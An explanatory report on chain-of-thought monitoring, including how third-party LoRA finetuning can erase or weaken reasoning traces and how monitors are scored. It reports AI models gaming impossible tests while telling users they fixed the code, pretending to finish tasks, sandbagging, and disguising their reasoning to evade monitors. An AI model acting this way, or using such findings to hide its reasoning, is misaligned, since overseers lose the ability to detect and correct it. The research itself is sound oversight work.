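# Chain-of-thought monitorability after cheap third-party finetuning

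## Reasoning traces, adapters and how monitorability is measured

Chain-of-thought monitoring means overseeing AI systems by reading what they write while they work. Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought (CoT) or reasoning trace, sometimes contains things the answer leaves out, including plain statements that the model is about to cheat. A second model can read the trace and flag problems. OpenAI already monitors its reasoning models and internally deployed agents this way, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026).

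Chain-of-thought monitoring works only while the reasoning trace stays informative, and the developer isn't the only one who can change the trace. Anyone who downloads a model's weights or pays for a finetuning service can train the model further, sometimes for less than the price of a dinner. This third-party finetuning often trains only an adapter, a small add-on to the model, and its purpose may be ordinary, such as teaching a new task or a house style. It may still change how the model writes out its reasoning.

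### Reasoning models and their monitors

The first chains of thought came from prompting chat models to think step by step. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering, and reward them for good answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the large AI laboratories, likens the trace in this kind of training to the model's internal activations, because nobody grades it directly and training shapes it only through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer. A trace can therefore contain material that the developer would penalise in the answer. In a prompted chat model, however, the step-by-step reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the output.

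A CoT monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the trace along with other information and flags suspicious cases. The operator can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case to a person.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, published by OpenAI in December 2025) includes a coding task whose tests are meant to be impossible to pass honestly, so a model that passes them has cheated. In one trace, the model considers tricking the tests by tampering with the program's clock, and writes that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating" (monkey patching means overwriting a function while the program runs). A monitor could easily flag this. In another trace, the model hacks the tests, writes nothing about doing so, and tells the user that it has implemented the fix. A monitor that sees only this second trace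 has no evidence of the cheating.

### Finetuning, and what an adapter costs

The two main forms of finetuning are supervised finetuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the trainer supplies example responses and adjusts the model's weights until it imitates them. If the examples include traces, the model learns to imitate those too. In RL, the model generates responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may depend on the answer alone or on the trace as well.

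Korbak and colleagues warn that grading the trace directly, for example on brevity or style, might make it a worse guide to how the model reached its decision. Grading only the answer can have a milder version of the same effect, because some of the same weights produce both the trace and the answer. They had developers in mind, but a third party can also put either kind of pressure on the trace without knowing it.

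Full finetuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the leading cheap alternative, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Suppose a layer holds a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The number $r$ is the rank of the adapter. Only $B$ and $A$ change during training, and $B$ starts at zero, so that the model begins exactly where its developer left it. The trainer adjusts $rm + rn = r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and rank 32 that is 32 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 1.6%.

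*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by Thinking Machines, a company that sells finetuning, gives total adapter parameter counts for Llama-3.1-8B, which itself has eight billion parameters. A rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters, and a rank-256 adapter on all layers has about 700 million. The count is proportional to the rank, so a rank-32 adapter has a little under 90 million. At two bytes per parameter, its file is roughly 175 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

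Such a small file can still change a model substantially. In Thinking Machines' experiments, a well-configured LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium-sized SFT datasets. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could store, and in some runs when each training step used a large batch of examples. For RL on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines explains this by the small amount of information RL provides. One of its runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), the run provides 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter has almost ten times that many parameters. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, estimates that LoRA saves about a third of the compute.

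These experiments measured loss and correct answers, not what a monitor could learn from the traces. But they do show that an adapter can change how a model reasons in writing. On a harder mathematics dataset, the traces grew longer as RL went on, and the model began to backtrack and check its own work, both with adapters and with full finetuning.

Third-party finetuning is cheap. Tinker, a finetuning service run by Thinking Machines, charges separately for reading prompts, generating text and training (Thinking Machines, *Models & Pricing*). *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), a post on a cloud vendor's blog, gives the training charge for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, as $0.44 per million tokens from 17 July 2026. At that rate, training on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each for three passes, or 30 million tokens, would cost $13.20. Huynh estimates that Tinker costs two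 to four times as much as raw computing for models this small, so renting a graphics processor directly might cost between $3 and $7. Reinforcement learning costs more, with 320,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each coming to about $141 in training charges, plus the charge for generating them. Very large models are also available. Tinker added Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, when it opened to everyone in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

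### Who is in a position to monitor

Whether anybody can read the traces of a finetuned model depends on who trains it and who runs it. Three arrangements cover most cases.

A user may download open weights, train an adapter and run the resulting model on private machines. Only that user can then monitor the reasoning traces, because the developer never sees them. If the user's own conduct needs monitoring, nobody independent can do it.

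A customer may instead send training data to the developer's own finetuning service. The developer trains and hosts the model, and can run a monitor over every raw trace. The customer gets what the interface returns, often a summary. Guan and colleagues left Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series out of their comparison for this reason. Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested Claude 4.5 models in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, but had to give their monitor summaries instead of raw traces.

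How much a summary loses is uncertain. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, access to the raw traces of OpenAI's GPT-5 raised the rate at which monitors caught it by more than 50 percentage points. The summarised traces of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped far less, but METR's monitors already caught Sonnet very often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of access: internal activations, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. They expect each step away from the activations to lose or distort something. A summary might drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs. Their experiments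 cover only the activations and the raw trace, so the loss from summaries remains a reasonable guess.

In the remaining arrangement, a deployer installs an adapter that a third party trained. The deployer runs the model and can monitor its raw traces, but knows only what the third party disclosed about the training data and rewards. Adapters are small enough that one server can hold many in memory and serve them all at once, so a single monitor may have to cover many models that share a base but behave differently.

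Tinker trains models on its developer's own machines, but users can download the saved checkpoints, according to Sacra's company profile *Thinking Machines*. The developer may therefore never see a reasoning trace from the model in use.

### Legibility, faithfulness, monitorability, controllability

A finetuned model's trace can go wrong in several ways, and a test for one can miss the others.

Legibility is whether a reader can follow the trace. Guan and colleagues imagine a model whose output is entirely faithful but in French, and a monitor that can't process French. The monitor fails even though the output contains all the information. A monitor that can process French would not have this problem.

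Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects what determined the model's answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they use proxies. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives a second model the answer and trace from the model being tested, then has it predict that model's answer to a slightly altered question. The score is based on how much the trace improves these predictions.

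A trace can be useful to a monitor without being completely faithful. The 2026 post by Guan and colleagues gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down 2 × 2 = 4. The trace omits a step of the computation, but any monitor that knows the arithmetic can still follow it. They conclude that faithfulness matters for oversight only so far as it affects monitorability. That seems right by definition, but the example is an easy one, because a monitor can fill in missing arithmetic from common knowledge and can't do the same for a missing motive.

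Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the evidence it has, whether the model shows a given behaviour. It depends on the monitor as much as on the trace. Li and colleagues had a reasoning model analyse pieces of code for security holes and a jury of three OpenAI models judge its analyses. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. It gave exactly the right verdict on 42% of 59 fresh cases, while always replying "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the model claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, which is wrong because the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

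Two humans with the same material agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while the jury's agreement with either was about 0.15. This suggests the traces were readable and contained evidence that a competent reader could use. Li and colleagues also found some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the computation. Removing an internal direction associated with "this code has a vulnerability" changed 15 of 59 verdicts, a small margin over the 5 to 11 changed by removing random directions. They say newer models would probably make better monitors.

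Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its own trace. High controllability is a concern because the model could leave out whatever a monitor looks for. But some forms of control, such as writing the trace in capital letters on request, may leave it just as revealing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared twelve models on instructions taken partly from CoT-Control, the benchmark for controllability, and found no consistent link between more control and less monitorability. On a physics test, models that were better at adding things to their traces or changing the style tended to be more monitorable (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), while those better at avoiding a word or the first person tended to be less monitorable (−0.55 and −0.37). These figures only describe the models in the sample, because the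 sample is small and several of the monitorability scores bunch near the top or bottom of the scale.

A low controllability score may also be too reassuring, because it can partly reflect a verbal habit rather than an inability to control reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B opens its reasoning with "Okay" more than 99% of the time, whatever its instructions. Barring just "Okay" and "Alright" as first words raised average compliance from 0.078 to 0.254.

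### Scoring a monitor

Guan and colleagues measure monitorability with a score they write as g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. It multiplies the true positive rate (TPR), the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, by the true negative rate (TNR), the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 95% of the innocent ones scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect TPR but a TNR of zero, so it scores 0. Flagging cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a reported score of 0.3 is only slightly better than chance.

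They avoid more familiar metrics because those also depend on how often a model misbehaves. This matters for finetuned models because finetuning can change how often a model misbehaves as well as how openly. Take a monitor with a TPR and a TNR of 0.99. If half of all cases involve misbehavior, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.99. If one case in a thousand does, F1 drops to about 0.17, though neither the monitor nor the legibility of the traces has changed. The g-mean² is 0.98 both times.

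However, g-mean² doesn't measure the operator's workload. If 10 of 10,000 traces are bad, the monitor that scored 0.855 catches 9 of them and raises about 500 false alarms.

Computing either rate requires knowing which cases are actually bad, and for a question like "did the hint influence the model?" nobody can look up the answer. The OpenAI framework uses three types of evaluation to get around this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) includes 13 evaluations of these types, in 24 environments.

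**Intervention evaluations** change the input and test whether the behaviour changes. For example, the experimenter runs a multiple-choice question many times, with and without a line reporting that a Stanford professor favours answer D. Suppose the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the D answers, though the experimenter can't tell which ones. The monitor therefore gets full marks for sensitivity if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of the D answers. This threshold is lenient because the true share can be higher. In Guan and colleagues' version of the example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint accounts for 94% of the D answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get full marks. For true negatives, the score combines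 the rates from the runs with and without the hint. The monitor is told in both cases that the hint was present, so it cannot succeed just by noticing which prompt was used.

If a model hardly reacts to the intervention in this kind of test, some questions will still show an apparent effect by chance, and the monitor's score will drop because it fails to detect an influence that never existed. In one OpenAI training run, monitorability on a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seemed to fall late in RL. In a 2026 post, Guan and colleagues traced the fall to noise. They now sample each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, use 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is real, and compute the score on the rest. Under that rule, too few valid questions remained after about step 600 to report a score. Comparisons of a model before and after finetuning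 could have the same problem, because finetuning may well change how strongly the model responds to a hint.

**Process evaluations** use problems with a short list of possible solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres in its average lifetime. Experts listed three routes to the answer, including the Lorentz factor and the invariance of the spacetime interval. If the model answers correctly, it has almost certainly taken one of these routes, and the monitor has to find it in the trace. A wrong answer doesn't rule out a valid route, since the model may have made an arithmetic error. This type of evaluation therefore has no true negatives, and Guan and colleagues set the TNR to 1. As a result, a monitor that always answered yes would get a perfect score, the opposite of what happens in the other evaluations. They guard against this with a separate set of hand-written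 negatives.

**Outcome-property evaluations** test for a property that can be determined from the output itself, as in the coding task with the impossible tests. These come closest to measuring what an overseer wants to know, but the labels can be unclear. In two sabotage tests, the monitors often flagged a model that had tried to carry out the sabotage and failed, and the original labels counted this as a false alarm. Guan and colleagues filtered out part of the data to address this problem.

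A monitor can also score well without using any information from the trace. Li and colleagues report a monitor that correctly judged, in all 22 cases, whether a false appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. For this reason, the OpenAI framework scores monitors separately when they are given only the trace, only actions and answers, or everything together. In almost every setting, monitors given only the trace did much better than those given only actions and answers, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

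Duzan and Stickland put the OpenAI suite's overall g-mean² scores at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. On four test settings of their own, they got 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81. A g-mean² score is evidently hard to interpret without knowing which tests produced it. A study of finetuning's effect therefore needs to use the same tests and the same monitor before and after finetuning.

### Why a trace should reveal anything

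Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect informative traces, and they differ in how well they should survive further training.

One reason a model writes out its reasoning is necessity. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, computes each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed near the top can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the model then reads. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. Such reasoning is load-bearing, meaning that the model could not do the task without it.

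The other source is disclosure, which they call the propensity to think out loud. Models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. This exposes some misbehaviour that would otherwise go unseen, but they do not regard the tendency as robust. They also admit that nobody knows how much of the success of CoT monitoring so far comes from each source. The proportion matters for finetuning, which is meant to change a model's habits. A cheap adapter could presumably remove a habit of disclosure more easily than it could enable the model to do long reasoning without writing it down.

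*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that written reasoning begins to drive the answer only as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do. On easy tasks, the model reaches its answer by some internal shortcut and the trace plays no real part, so errors in the trace cause false alarms and a clean trace proves nothing. In one test from the OpenAI suite, images are missing or tools are broken, and a model misbehaves simply by pretending that it finished the job. Guan and colleagues found traces in this test that gave no sign of the lie, and suggest that lying in this way probably takes no reasoning.

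Early evidence was encouraging for tasks that require reasoning. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether models could solve hard science questions while disguising their reasoning as work in a different science. Two Gemini models could not evade the monitor without a large loss of accuracy. In August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with two Claude models and GPT-4o, on 152 questions where reasoning made a large difference to the score. Even GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker than the models it monitored, scored 0.82 at distinguishing disguised from ordinary reasoning, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The stronger o3 reached 0.94.

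These were chat models prompted to think step by step. When METR turned on the Claude models' reasoning mode, the monitor caught them nearly every time, because they began their traces by stating the plan to disguise their reasoning. METR was not much reassured, because the plan had come from the prompt. A model with subtler aims of its own, or one trained against a monitor, might not state its plan.

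Korbak and colleagues raise a deeper objection to their own argument. If a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, some of that reasoning will appear in the trace, but the incriminating part may not. For example, a long calculation about which files a program touches reads the same whether it is used to repair the program or to damage it. The model needs the calculation, but a monitor would find nothing wrong with it.

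Duzan and Stickland ran the best test of how much this matters. They gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark, for instance that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. The models changed their choice in 31% to 53% of cases. A monitor that knew exactly which remark to look for detected its influence in only 16% of the switches. When the user ordered the model to act on the remark and conceal it, detection rose to 62%, because the models tended to mention the order in their traces. This is a reason to be careful with experiments like METR's, where the model is told to hide something.

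They then split the damaging fact into linked facts scattered through the prompt (the airline belongs to one company, which contracts to another, which paid a fine), so that the model had to connect them before it could react. For the remarks that could be split up this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%, though the monitor still missed about half. The gain varied widely between models. Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini. In a separate setting, where models chose software libraries for a coding task, the monitor had caught 93% of switches without the prompts being changed in this way.

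The length of the chains may be the more worrying detail. Six links were enough to make most of the models reason in writing, but it took fifteen for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. As models manage more without writing anything down, fewer tasks will require written reasoning that a monitor can read.

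## Experiments with ordinary finetuning: new tasks and shorter reasoning

Most people who finetune a reasoning model have no particular interest in its reasoning trace. They want the model to learn a task or to stop using thousands of tokens on every question. They usually teach a task by training on questions and answers with no reasoning in between, and they reduce token use by training the model to produce shorter traces. Either method can leave a monitor with less reasoning to read.

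### Task data without reasoning traces

Most datasets for customising a model pair an instruction with a good response that has no reasoning trace for the model to imitate. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) finetuned four open-weight reasoning models on such data and counted how many of their responses still had a trace.

Twist and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on traces from its larger model R1. They trained a rank-16 adapter for each model on 2,674 chemistry questions, whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace. Training lasted three epochs (passes over the data), or about 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested each model on 256 new chemistry questions, 256 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 256 programming tasks from EvalPlus. They ran everything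 with two random seeds and averaged the results.

Their main measure, the valid reasoning rate, is the share of responses with a reasoning trace that is non-empty, finished and separate from the answer. It doesn't check whether the trace makes sense, so a page of gibberish would count as valid. They also report accuracy on only the responses with valid traces. If the valid reasoning rate falls while this conditional accuracy holds steady, the model can still reason but does so less often. They treat this pattern as the signature of "reasoning-trace collapse", their term for the loss of valid traces during finetuning.

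The table gives percentages before and after training, using each model's default format for examples without a trace.

| Model | Chemistry: accuracy | Chemistry: valid traces | Maths: accuracy | Maths: valid traces | Maths: accuracy given a valid trace | Code: valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9 → 54.1 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 95.3 → 79.5 | 98.4 → 60.2 | 96.8 → 98.4 | 93.8 → 92.0 |
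| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8 → 19.9 | 83.6 → 59.2 | 96.5 → 41.4 | 99.6 → 44.9 | 96.9 → 92.2 | 99.2 → 97.3 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4 → 54.5 | 57.4 → 0.2 | 85.9 → 69.9 | 93.8 → 58.6 | 89.2 → 76.0 | 91.4 → 68.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0 → 53.5 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 94.5 → 92.4 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 94.5 → 92.5 | 89.8 → 88.5 |

After finetuning, Qwen3-8B, Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B almost stopped writing out their reasoning on chemistry questions, while their accuracy rose by about 20 to 25 points. Judged by accuracy alone, the training would have looked successful. The finetuned models were more accurate without a reasoning trace than the original models had been on questions where they completed one (40% to 52%). Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning rate on chemistry had fallen to about 10% by step 400, after 1,600 examples, which was less than one pass through the data.

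Maths wasn't in the training data, but three of the four models lost many of their traces there too. For Qwen3-8B, 60.2% of responses had a valid trace, and 98.4% of those were right, which accounts for 59.2 of the 79.5 points of accuracy. Another 18.2% had a truncated trace and never reached an answer. The remaining 20.3 points must therefore come from the 21.7% with an empty trace, so about 93% of those were right. Presumably they were mostly the easier problems. The drop in accuracy came from the unfinished traces, while about a fifth of all responses were correct but had no reasoning for a monitor to read.

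Almost all of Olmo-3-7B's failures were truncated reasoning traces. On maths, over half its responses stopped partway through the trace, hardly any of them because they had hit the length limit. A monitor would still see the part the model wrote.

The valid reasoning rate limits how many bad cases a monitor can catch if it reads only traces. The monitor in the earlier example caught 90% of bad cases and cleared 95% of innocent ones, for a g-mean² of 0.855. If only 60% of responses had a trace, traces were missing equally often from bad and innocent cases, and the monitor never flagged a response without one, it would catch 54% of bad cases and clear 97% of innocent ones, for a g-mean² of 0.52. With no traces at all, it would score 0.

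Empty traces are at least easy to detect. A deployer could count them with a few lines of code before installing a third party's adapter, but the count has to cover the domain of the finetuning data. When Twist and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on code instead of chemistry, its traces collapsed most clearly on code, the one domain where chemistry training had left them almost unchanged.

### Why the loss function teaches omission

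Supervised finetuning minimises a loss that adds up, over the tokens of each example response, how improbable the model found them:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response. A reasoning model puts its trace between an opening and a closing marker. If a training example has no trace, the trainer usually either includes both markers with nothing between them, which is Qwen3-8B's default, or leaves both out, which is the default for the other three models.

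In the version with empty markers, the closing marker comes right after the opening one in every example. Before finetuning, a reasoning model almost always writes something between them, so it might give the closing marker a probability of 0.001 at that point. That token then adds 6.9 to the loss, while an easily predictable word in the answer might add 0.1. Because the token is the same in every example, the model can learn it without learning any chemistry. Training soon pushes its probability towards 1, and the model then closes its trace as soon as it opens it.

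No example contains any reasoning, so nothing in the loss trains the model to keep reasoning as it did before. The rest of each example trains it to produce a good answer after an empty trace, so skipping the reasoning gradually stops lowering its accuracy on that kind of question. Leaving out the markers has much the same effect, except that the model learns to start with the answer instead of an opening marker.

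The choice between the two formats greatly affected how many traces the models kept. With empty markers, Llama-R1-8B kept 71% of its chemistry traces and all of its maths traces, compared with 0% and 59% under its default. Qwen3-8B kept 96% of its maths traces when Twist and colleagues left the markers out, and 60% when they put them in. The default was the worse choice for three of the four models and made little difference for Nemotron-7B. A third party may therefore do more damage by following the documentation than by ignoring it.

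Lower learning rates delayed the collapse, but the models also learned less chemistry. In a single run to check the effect of model size, Qwen3-14B lost its chemistry traces as quickly as the smaller models.

### Masking the loss

If the loss on the empty trace causes the trouble, the trainer can leave it out. This takes a mask $m_t$ that is 0 for the tokens of the empty trace and 1 for the rest:

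$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The empty trace still precedes the answer during training, but the loss excludes it. Twist and colleagues tested this mask and a wider one that also covers the prompt. For comparison, they trained on traces that GPT-5-mini wrote for the chemistry questions. Each cell below gives the final valid reasoning rate on chemistry, then accuracy, both in percent.

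| Model | Default, no mask | Empty trace masked | Trace and prompt masked | Teacher-written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 / 54.1 | 81.4 / 42.8 | 83.0 / 45.1 | 99.2 / 50.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 59.2 / 19.9 | 61.9 / 20.7 | 71.3 / 31.8 | 23.6 / 10.9 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0.2 / 54.5 | 61.7 / 41.8 | 53.7 / 38.9 | 98.2 / 55.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.0 / 53.5 | 75.4 / 44.3 | 82.0 / 50.0 | 97.9 / 44.7 |

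On maths, both masks kept the valid reasoning rate at 99% or above for every model except Olmo-3-7B, which reached 69% with the narrower mask and 53% with the wider one. Masking needs no extra data and adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

However, masking lowered accuracy on chemistry by 9 to 11 points for Qwen3-8B and 13 to 16 points for Llama-R1-8B. A customer who trains both versions and compares them on the task will pick the more accurate one, which has stopped reasoning, unless somebody has asked for a trace.

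The teacher-written traces did better on both counts for Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B, but a valid reasoning rate near 100% may overstate their quality. GPT-5-mini was given each question with its correct answer and wrote steps leading to that answer. A model that imitates such traces is learning to justify an answer that was already known. Its traces may look complete but reveal little about how it would have reached an answer on its own, and this problem wouldn't show up in the valid reasoning rate.

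The traces that remain after ordinary finetuning seem sound. GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 valid maths traces from the original Qwen3-8B to be correct, and 92 of 100 from the finetuned version. As Twist and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't establish that the traces produced the answers.

### Whether a finetuner would want traces

A team could avoid the problem by training on good reasoning traces, if it had a reason to. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) looked for such a reason in a typical commercial task, sorting financial headlines into 35 event types. They trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-8B on 200,000 headlines, with labels and traces from Qwen3-32B.

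Training on the labels alone raised accuracy from 77% to about 80%. It improved the model's probabilities more, raising the share of headlines for which the right label got the highest probability from 53% to between 80% and 84% in the best runs. Adding traces didn't help. In one pair of runs with the same optimiser settings, it lowered that share from 83% to 72% and left accuracy at about 80%. Shortening the traces before training recovered part of the lost calibration, which is how well the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Training with traces slightly raised the score on one general knowledge benchmark, and changes on the other general tests were within noise.

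Ashkboos and colleagues ran all their tests with the model's reasoning mode switched off, so their results don't show whether either kind of training preserves the trace. The comparison is also a little unfair to models trained to write a trace before the label. But many classifiers run with reasoning off because it is faster, and for those, the result is an incentive to leave traces out of the training data. The traces averaged 474 tokens, so including them would add about 95 million tokens to one pass over the data. This would cost only about $42 at Tinker's July 2026 rate for Qwen3-8B, excluding the cost of generating the traces with the teacher, but it seems to bring no benefit.

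### Traces that stop mattering, and reasoning that comes back

A model can also keep writing a reasoning trace after finetuning while its answer stops depending on that trace. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reported early signs of this in chat models prompted to reason step by step. They trained adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and finetuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, mostly on questions and answers without reasoning. Then they cut off each model's trace after a quarter, half or three quarters of its steps and asked for an answer. If the answer is the same as with the full trace, the missing steps probably didn't influence it.

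After Llama was finetuned on medical or common-sense questions, its answers changed less often when Lobo and colleagues cut the trace short, so the answers depended less on the trace. The result was similar when they replaced later steps with filler, and when they used adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32. In one example about a man with a painful eye, the finetuned Llama wrote nearly the same sentence about his symptoms at every step. The valid reasoning rate would not distinguish this repetition from an argument, provided the trace finished.

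GPT-4 hardly changed after finetuning, and Lobo and colleagues suggest this is because larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a task. But even before finetuning, GPT-4's answers mostly stayed the same when parts of its reasoning were cut. Its reasoning already had little influence on its answers, so the result is weak evidence that size protects a model from this effect.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) distinguishes a model's habit of reasoning from its ability to reason. Sheikh trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on Tinker and tested the models on 221 competition maths problems. After a short, harsh round of training on everyday instructions, none of the 9B models that Sheikh checked opened a reasoning block on its own, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. When Sheikh opened the block for them, most again solved about 95%.

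The models skipped written reasoning even though these problems evidently needed it. So a model may not write out its reasoning even when a task requires it, but it will then do the task badly. This is less of a worry for oversight, because a model that can't do a task can't do much harm with it either. The chemistry results are more troubling because the written reasoning vanished and performance improved.

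For some models, opening the reasoning block did not fully restore accuracy. Sheikh had trained one model on 579 worked solutions, each repeated about eight times, and another on 4,480 different solutions, each used once. Both solved about 95% of the problems. After one ordinary pass over 8,544 instructions, the model trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, even with its reasoning block opened, while the other stayed at 94.8%. The harsher round lowered the repeated-solutions model to 59.3%. A third model, trained on the same 579 problems but with a fresh solution each time, was not harmed, so the damage came from repeating identical texts and not from the small number of problems.

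Popular recipes for cheap reasoning models train on a thousand solutions or fewer, repeated 5 to 15 times. A third party who adapts such a model may inherit this weakness without knowing, because the model's accuracy beforehand doesn't reveal it. The damage is hard to predict, and ranged from 13 to 61 points across the problem sets and training runs that Sheikh put through the same harsh round.

The damage was also easy to undo. Five training updates on 160 new worked solutions closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on chat responses that showed the reasoning format but contained almost no mathematics did equally well. The adapter had suppressed the reasoning without erasing it. Sheikh measured accuracy, so it is unknown whether the restored traces would be as useful to a monitor as the old ones.

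### Three ways to shorten a trace

Training for brevity acts on the trace more directly. Korbak and colleagues had warned that this kind of pressure might make traces less informative. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B by reinforcement learning on 2,223 competition maths problems, using three published methods.

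ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at a fixed length, here 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, and rewards the model if it has given the right answer by then. Attempts that finish before the limit earn no extra reward for being shorter.

L1 puts a target length in the prompt and reduces the reward for a correct answer in proportion to how far the response is from that length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

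The group length penalty (GLP) compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If the shortest has $n_{\min}$ tokens and the longest $n_{\max}$, a correct attempt of $n$ tokens earns a bonus proportional to

$$0.5 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

If attempts range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, this comes to 0.5 for the shortest, 0 for one of 2,000 tokens and −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers get no bonus for being short, though they can be penalized for being long. Unlike ThinkPrune, GLP keeps pushing for shorter traces no matter how short they already are.

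ThinkPrune, GLP and L1 at three targets, on three models, make 15 settings. Traces became up to about 75% shorter.

### Simulatability gain

Lewis-Lim and colleagues scored faithfulness by how much a trace helps a second model, the predictor, to guess answers to related questions. In one of their seven tasks, for example, it knows whether the trained model thinks one patient has diabetes, and guesses the verdict on a similar patient. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are the shares of correct guesses without and with the trace, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

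$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. A trace that makes every guess correct scores 100%, one that doesn't help scores 0%, and a misleading one can score below 0%.

For the original Olmo3-7B, the predictors were right 64.18% of the time without the trace and 77.92% with it, a gain of 13.74 points out of a possible 35.82, or 38.4%. After L1 training with the 512-token target, they were right 65.22% of the time without the trace and 72.72% with it, a gain of 7.5 points out of a possible 34.78, or about 21.5%. By this measure, the trace's usefulness to the predictors fell by nearly half.

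NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but shortening the reasoning didn't always lower it. ThinkPrune cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% with no significant effect on NSG, and GLP cut them by 65% while NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

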